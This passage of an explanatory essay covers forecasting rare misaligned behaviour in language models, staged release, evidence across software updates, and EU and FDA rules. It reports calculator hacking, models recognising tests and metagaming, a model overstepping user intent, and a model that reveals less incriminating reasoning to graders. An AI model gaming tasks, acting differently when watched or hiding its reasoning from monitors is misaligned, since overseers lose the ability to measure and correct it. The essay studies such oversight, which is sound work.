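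The published forecasts were therefore less accurate but more credible, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit later events. The same is true of the forecasts registered on 6 March, which did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The researchers registered two assumptions that determine what this rules out: the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and there are at most ten new kinds.

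To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, each of the ten kinds can have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an expected count of 20 in the sample, so the threshold is

20 / 700,000 = 0.00286%,

or one reply in 35,000. The rule of three would give one in 233,000 for a single known behaviour that the graders never miss. The threshold here is almost seven times higher because the audit has to see a new behaviour several times and may have to find several behaviours. A new behaviour could also be as common as some that OpenAI already tracks and still fall below the threshold. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, for example.

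The assumption that the audit finds every behaviour that appears more than ten times is hard to justify. Williams and colleagues tested the audit on calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective test on a fairly common behaviour. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is consistent with an audit that catches only 5% of new behaviours. If the audit reliably caught only behaviours that appeared at least 100 times, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%, or one reply in 5,500.

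### Whether the model can tell it is in a simulation

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replaying real conversations should help, because they contain few of the usual signs of a test.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched the reasoning for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading the model.

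| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84% to 76% |

The simulation was far closer to real use than the tests were, but it was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own earlier replies. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, which might be noticeably unlike its own.

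Later results are less reassuring. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mix of models, so Astra may just raise the possibility more readily than they do. OpenAI gives more weight to a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick out the real work and chose Astra's simulated work 42.6% of the time. But Astra is more capable than Sol and may be better at telling the two apart.

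In the same simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The difference was slightly larger when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, so Astra's expressed awareness of evaluation does not explain it. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The graders also judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Part of the difference could therefore be because the graders missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

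Measured awareness of being tested also depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research found it in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. In Apollo's tests for the Astra card, the rates were 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra at the same reasoning setting. A low rate on one set of tests therefore doesn't establish that a model will fail to recognise another set.

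### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues had three models write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

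*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its rate in real use. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

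Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment. They acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

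An outsider can use WildChat to make a forecast but can't score it, because the real rates come from private conversations and only OpenAI can measure them.

### How timing affects credibility

The study contains examples of almost every degree of credibility that timing can give a claim.

| When someone fixed the claim | Example | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the outcome | The explanation for the calculator-hacking error | People can find an explanation for almost any result |
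| After the outcome was available, using a general method | The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Researchers may have kept the choices that worked |
| After the events, but before seeing the outcome | The GPT-5.4 forecasts of 20 April | Someone may have looked, or heard how the model behaved |
| Before the events | The GPT-5.4 system card | The developer measures the outcome and reports the score |
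| Before the events, with an outsider measuring the outcome | None in this study | The outsider may lack full access or use poor graders |

The last of these would be the best evidence for a certifier. It requires the developer to publish the forecast and the graders before release, and to give an outsider enough access to draw the sample and run the graders. Privacy makes this difficult, but the outsider could work inside the company and publish only total counts.

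Even a forecast fixed before the events should be compared with a simple alternative, because anyone can correctly forecast that most rates will hardly change. Williams and colleagues deserve credit for comparing their forecasts with an alternative that did better.

A developer can also change the outcome after making the forecast. OpenAI updates the instructions that ChatGPT receives, and for many behaviours the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. If a developer forecasts a high rate and then fixes the problem, the forecast will look wrong even though it served its purpose. The record should therefore include any changes made after release.

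Publishing unfavourable forecasts adds some credibility, since a developer selecting results would tend to leave them out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes one such case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in the simulation. OpenAI reported the increase and still released the model, saying the absolute numbers were low.

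### What a good record says about new behaviours

A record of past forecasts can help an assessor set a margin of error for the next one. If the error for a new category of behaviour is equally likely to rank anywhere among the errors for the 20 existing categories, the new forecast has a one in 21 chance of being too low by a larger factor than any of the earlier ones. The worst of those was 21 times too low, so multiplying a new forecast by 21 gives an upper bound with about 95% confidence. A forecast of one in 100,000 would give an upper bound of about one in 4,800.

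The same reasoning gives a multiplier of only about five for GPT-5.2's old rates. For behaviours the previous model already showed, the old rates would therefore have given tighter bounds than the simulation in many categories. The simulation is most useful for new behaviours, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, because old rates can't give any warning of them.

The multiplier applies only to behaviours like those in the record, which occurred between about 2 and 320 times per 100,000 replies in ordinary conversations, often enough for graders to count them. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Extrapolating from the worst queries in a test might help with such failures, but it introduces its own errors.

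A new model may also have tools or abilities that earlier conversations didn't call for. Suppose one model would never sabotage its user's work, and another would do so only with access to a company's entire computer system. If the earlier conversations never included that access, both models could produce the same replies in the simulation and the same accurate forecasts for all 20 categories. The forecasting record would then provide no evidence about which model the developer had.

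## Releasing in stages and updating the system

The outcome data that would justify releasing a new system often come only from the release, which is a problem for certifiers. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves with tools it has never had must eventually let someone use it with them. Similarly, Waymo could build up its record only by putting its cars on the road.

The usual solution is to release the system to a few users first and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast such a release can grow. They aim for a smaller claim than one about the lifetime failure rate, such as a 90% chance that a fleet's self-driving software causes no accident in the next year. A regulator can use that claim to allow one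 more year of operation, which provides more data.

### How a clean record permits more use

The assessor needs one prior belief, which is a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never fail. If the system does have a fault, nobody knows how often it will fail, so the method assumes the least favourable rate. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have got through its use so far without a failure. The chance of at least one failure during the next period, if that period contains k times as much use, is

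(1 − P)(u − u^(k+1)) / [P + (1 − P)u].

The numerator is the chance that the system is faulty, has a clean record, and fails in the next period. This chance is highest at an intermediate failure rate, because a system that fails very rarely will probably get through the next period, and one that fails often would probably have failed already. With P at 80% and k at 3, the worst value of u is about 0.6, and the chance of a failure in the next period is about 10%.

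The table gives the values of k for 95% confidence that the next period will be free of failures.

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Further use allowed, as a multiple of clean use so far |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

The last row reflects little more than the prior, because an assessor who is already 95% sure that a system never fails doesn't need a record. Littlewood and Strigini's prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, would allow only about 5% more use than the system has already had. An assessor who starts out 92% sure that the system never fails could allow almost a hundred times as much additional use. The speed of the release therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor can defend the prior.

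Bishop and colleagues give the example of a test fleet of driverless cars. The decision-maker has 80% prior confidence in the cars and wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident, so k is 3.

| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the third month, the nine cars could run for another 4.3 months, or the operator could add cars and use up the allowance sooner. A decision-maker who wanted 99% confidence at each stage would have to proceed much more slowly, because with the same prior, each stage could contain only about an eighth as much driving as all the earlier stages combined.

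### The risk to the first users

The first month in that schedule doesn't meet the 90% standard, because there is no record to multiply yet. The only justification for running the first car is the 80% prior, so the chance of an accident could be as high as 20%. The people in and around the car, including pedestrians who never agreed to it, bear a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable.

The risk over the whole release can also exceed 10%. Each stage has at most a 10% chance of an accident if the earlier stages had none, but a faulty system that keeps running will eventually have one. The total chance of an accident caused by a fault can therefore approach 20%, the probability the assessor originally gave to the cars being faulty.

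A staged release limits how many people a faulty system harms. Suppose each car causes an accident once every ten months on average, and the operator needs a week to notice the first accident and stop the fleet. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 23 more accidents in that week, while a fleet of nine would probably have none.

This protection depends on the assessor hearing about failures quickly. If accident reports take a month to arrive, at the end of the second month the assessor knows only how the first car did in the first month. That record allows three more vehicle-months of driving, which the three cars have just used, so the fleet would have to stop until the second month's reports arrive.

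### Where bootstrapping stops working

The method assumes that failures are independent and that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will drive, and that a summer without failures is poor evidence of safety in winter. They expect the assumptions to hold for a self-driving crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, but to hold only briefly for cars on public roads.

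Hardly anyone could claim 80% confidence that a learned driving system will never cause an accident, so the example uses a weaker belief, that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, that rate adds at most about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, which is small enough to ignore. By the time the fleet had driven the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, the added risk would be too large to ignore, because cars with exactly that accident rate would have had about four accidents on average.

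A single accident also destroys the assessor's confidence, which rested on the system never failing. Bishop and colleagues defend this reaction for the early stages. A car that just meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first ten million kilometres, so an early accident is a serious warning. They say they have no method yet for the middle period, when a good fleet has had a few accidents but too few to measure a rate.

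Growth shortens the period that a clean record covers. With a fleet of constant size and k at 5, one clean year supports five more. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, and the formula becomes

further time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × time so far,

so one clean year supports only about 1.45 more. In one of their examples, five vehicles run without an accident for two years, which is enough to support another ten years at that fleet size. When the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the ten years shrink to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the figure above 15 months.

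Software can reach new users much faster than a factory can build cars. Suppose a chatbot has had a million conversations without a serious failure and k is again 5. The record supports five million more conversations, and a service with 100 million conversations a day would reach that number in 72 minutes. To follow the rule, a developer has to give the new model to only a small share of users at first and increase that share as outcomes arrive.

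### What an update does to the record

Developers update learned systems often, and after each update they must decide how much the earlier data still counts as evidence. One option is to disregard it entirely. If a company that drove 17 million miles a month, as Waymo recently has, replaced its software every month and counted each version separately, a month without a death would give a 95% upper bound of one death per 5.6 million miles. That is about 16 times the human rate, and the company would have to start counting miles from zero again the next month.

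The opposite approach is to pool the records of all versions, which assumes that no update made the system worse. Suppose the earlier versions got through nine million trials without a failure and the new one has got through one million. The pooled bound is one failure in 3.3 million trials, while the bound from the new version's trials alone is one in 333,000. If the update had raised the failure rate to one in a million, the new version would still have a 37% chance of getting through its trials without a failure, and the pooled bound would then be less than a third of the true rate.

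When trials are easy to run and the limit is modest, starting again is usually better than relying on the old record. A limit of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and a developer can run that many automated tests on every version of a language model. The old record becomes valuable when the limit is very low or trials are hard to run, as with miles on public roads.

### Carrying evidence over

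Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course by extending conservative Bayesian inference from one system to two. As before, the assessor has a probability θ that the old version meets the engineers' goal. The assessor now adds a probability φ that the new version fails no more often than the old one. The least favourable prior has three parts:

- With probability θ + φ − 1, both versions only just meet the goal.
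- With probability 1 − θ, both versions are only just too dangerous.
- With probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is only just too dangerous.

A clean record for the old version makes the second possibility less likely, but only the new version's own record can rule out the third, in which the update itself created the danger. If θ and φ add up to 100% or less, the method supports no confidence.

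Zhao and colleagues continue their example of a fleet that must be as safe as human drivers. The assessor is 90% confident that the old version's death rate is 100 times lower than the human rate, and the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. The table shows how many miles the new version must then drive without a death. The middle two rows come from applying their formula to other values of φ.

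| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million.) The first row is the same as pooling, so pooling is correct only for an assessor who is certain the update did no harm. An assessor with a 1% doubt needs another 19 million miles.

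An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the new version meets the goal could ignore the old record and ask for 69 million miles. Using the old record reduces this requirement only if the assessor is at least about 95% sure that the update did no harm. At 80%, the assessor would still need at least about 160 million miles, however long the old version's clean record. Zhao and colleagues explain this apparent paradox by pointing out that believing the new version is probably no worse than the old one is weaker than believing directly that it meets the goal.

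An assessor who can justify both beliefs should use both. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) do this in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* for a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Because dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, they are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The 90% figure is a judgement based on the two percentages. They leave a formal method for deriving it, and the treatment of software changes, to later work.

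The assessor's confidence also falls as updates accumulate. An assessor who is 99% sure that each update did no harm may be only about 90% sure that none of ten updates did harm. A record from ten versions ago would then be no help in the example above.

Even 99% confidence that one update won't make the system worse is hard to justify from experience. By the rule for track records, it would take 98 earlier updates, none of which made the system worse. Confirming that for each update requires enough outcome data on the versions before and after it, which is the data the assessor was hoping not to have to collect. Simulations and repeated tests can show that a new version still handles known situations. They are weaker evidence about new mistakes, which a retrained network may make in situations that the old one handled well.

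### Why falling disengagements don't fill the gap

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports to forecast how often safety drivers would take over from test cars. They found that correcting for the models' past errors could improve the forecasts, which they recommend for planning road tests.

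Disengagements are a poor count of dangerous mistakes. Even if the count were perfect, its trend would summarise the effect of past updates, while the certifier needs to know the effect of the latest one. Zhao and colleagues describe this problem.

Suppose dangerous mistakes fall from one in 10,000 miles to one in 100,000 over several years, and then an update returns the rate to one in 10,000. The fitted trend still predicts about one mistake per 100,000 miles. The chance of the new version driving 5,000 miles without a mistake is 95% at the predicted rate and 61% at the true rate. Those clean miles would therefore give no reason to doubt the trend, and the forecast would stay wrong until mistakes began to occur.

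Zhao and colleagues add that researchers have rarely tested growth models at the high confidence levels, such as 99%, that a prior based on a trend would need.

### European and American rules

The European Union and the United States both let an approval cover some updates that the developer planned in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a check against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and documentation. Levy and Perl cite legal research that found developers largely certify their own systems.

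A substantial modification requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new software architecture or a new purpose as examples. A system that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't need a new assessment if the developer specified the changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. Standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

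Most systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to leave an old system alone, or to describe a large update as a small one. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The same regulation extends an existing permission to AI in regulated products, so more developers can test high-risk systems in real conditions before approval. This is the closest the Act comes to a staged release, but it sets no rule for how a test without problems should affect the size of the next one.

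The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, the data and tests that will check each one, the results that count as a pass, and the possible harms. An update that follows the plan and passes its tests needs no new application.

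| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Data before approval | Tests of accuracy and robustness, with no set failure rate or amount of use | Performance tests, and clinical data for the riskiest devices |
| Updates without a new approval | Changes that the first assessment covered, and minor ones | Changes within an approved plan, and minor ones |
| Data after approval | Performance monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and sometimes a required study |
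| Grounds for withdrawal | A breach of the rules, or a risk to health, safety or rights | Evidence that the device is unsafe or ineffective |

The EU column describes the monitoring and withdrawal rules as legislators adopted them in 2024. Neither regulatory system sets a failure rate at which an approval ends. An authority can act on a single alarming incident report, but it needs exposure data to notice that a moderate failure rate has doubled.

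A change plan fixes the pass mark in advance, as a registered test does. But the test usually measures accuracy on a set of patient records. It can also miss a series of small losses. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases of a disease, and the developer compares each version with the previous one, using a separate group of 500 patients with the disease for each version. A standard test at the 5% level would miss a fall of one percentage point about 87% of the time. After ten such falls, the device would detect only 80% of cases. Also comparing every version with the original would make a loss of that size hard to miss.

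### Provisional certification

A regulator could also certify a system in stages, by issuing a provisional certificate for a limited amount of use and extending it only if the outcomes supported the next stage. The main objection is that provisional approvals tend to become permanent, because follow-up studies arrive late and regulators rarely withdraw a product that people already use.

US drug regulation provides some evidence about releasing a product before its confirmatory data are complete. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious conditions on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, provided that the maker later confirms the benefit. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of the 104, or 13% of all the approvals, at least one trial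 was past its original completion date. This figure leaves out trials that had finished late.

The record for devices looks worse. Vinay Rathi and colleagues (2015) examined 28 high-risk devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. The agency had required 33 follow-up studies, and a few years later the makers had completed six. Some of the others may have been on schedule, since a study of an implant can take many years, but doctors were using the devices in the meantime.

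Regulators can be slow to withdraw a drug's approval even after a study fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 the confirmatory trial, which was the best evidence on the drug, found no benefit, but Makena stayed on sale until the agency withdrew the approval in 2023. A small number of withdrawals doesn't prove that regulators are too reluctant to act, because good initial decisions would also lead to few.

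Regulators can move much faster. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The harm was visible and the state said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so the case was easier to act on than a gradual rise in minor crashes would be. California could also suspend the permits immediately, while the FDA had to go through a contested process to remove Makena from the market.

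The objection is therefore strong against approvals that continue until someone proves they should end, because the maker profits from every month a study is late. A certificate that covers a fixed amount of use reverses the incentive, because the developer can't expand until the data arrive. Bootstrapping already works this way, since it sets the size of the next stage as a multiple of the clean use the assessor knows about.

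After a missed target, a better default than letting the certificate lapse completely is to freeze the release at its current size, or return it to the previous stage, while the developer collects more data. A system with half the permitted failure rate passes the shortest test only 22% of the time, so an automatic ban would remove many good systems. Some of their users might then go back to something more dangerous. The regulator would still need the power to stop the release at once after a serious failure. This requires the certificate to state in advance what counts as a failure, who counts failures and use, how much use each stage allows, and which updates restart the count.
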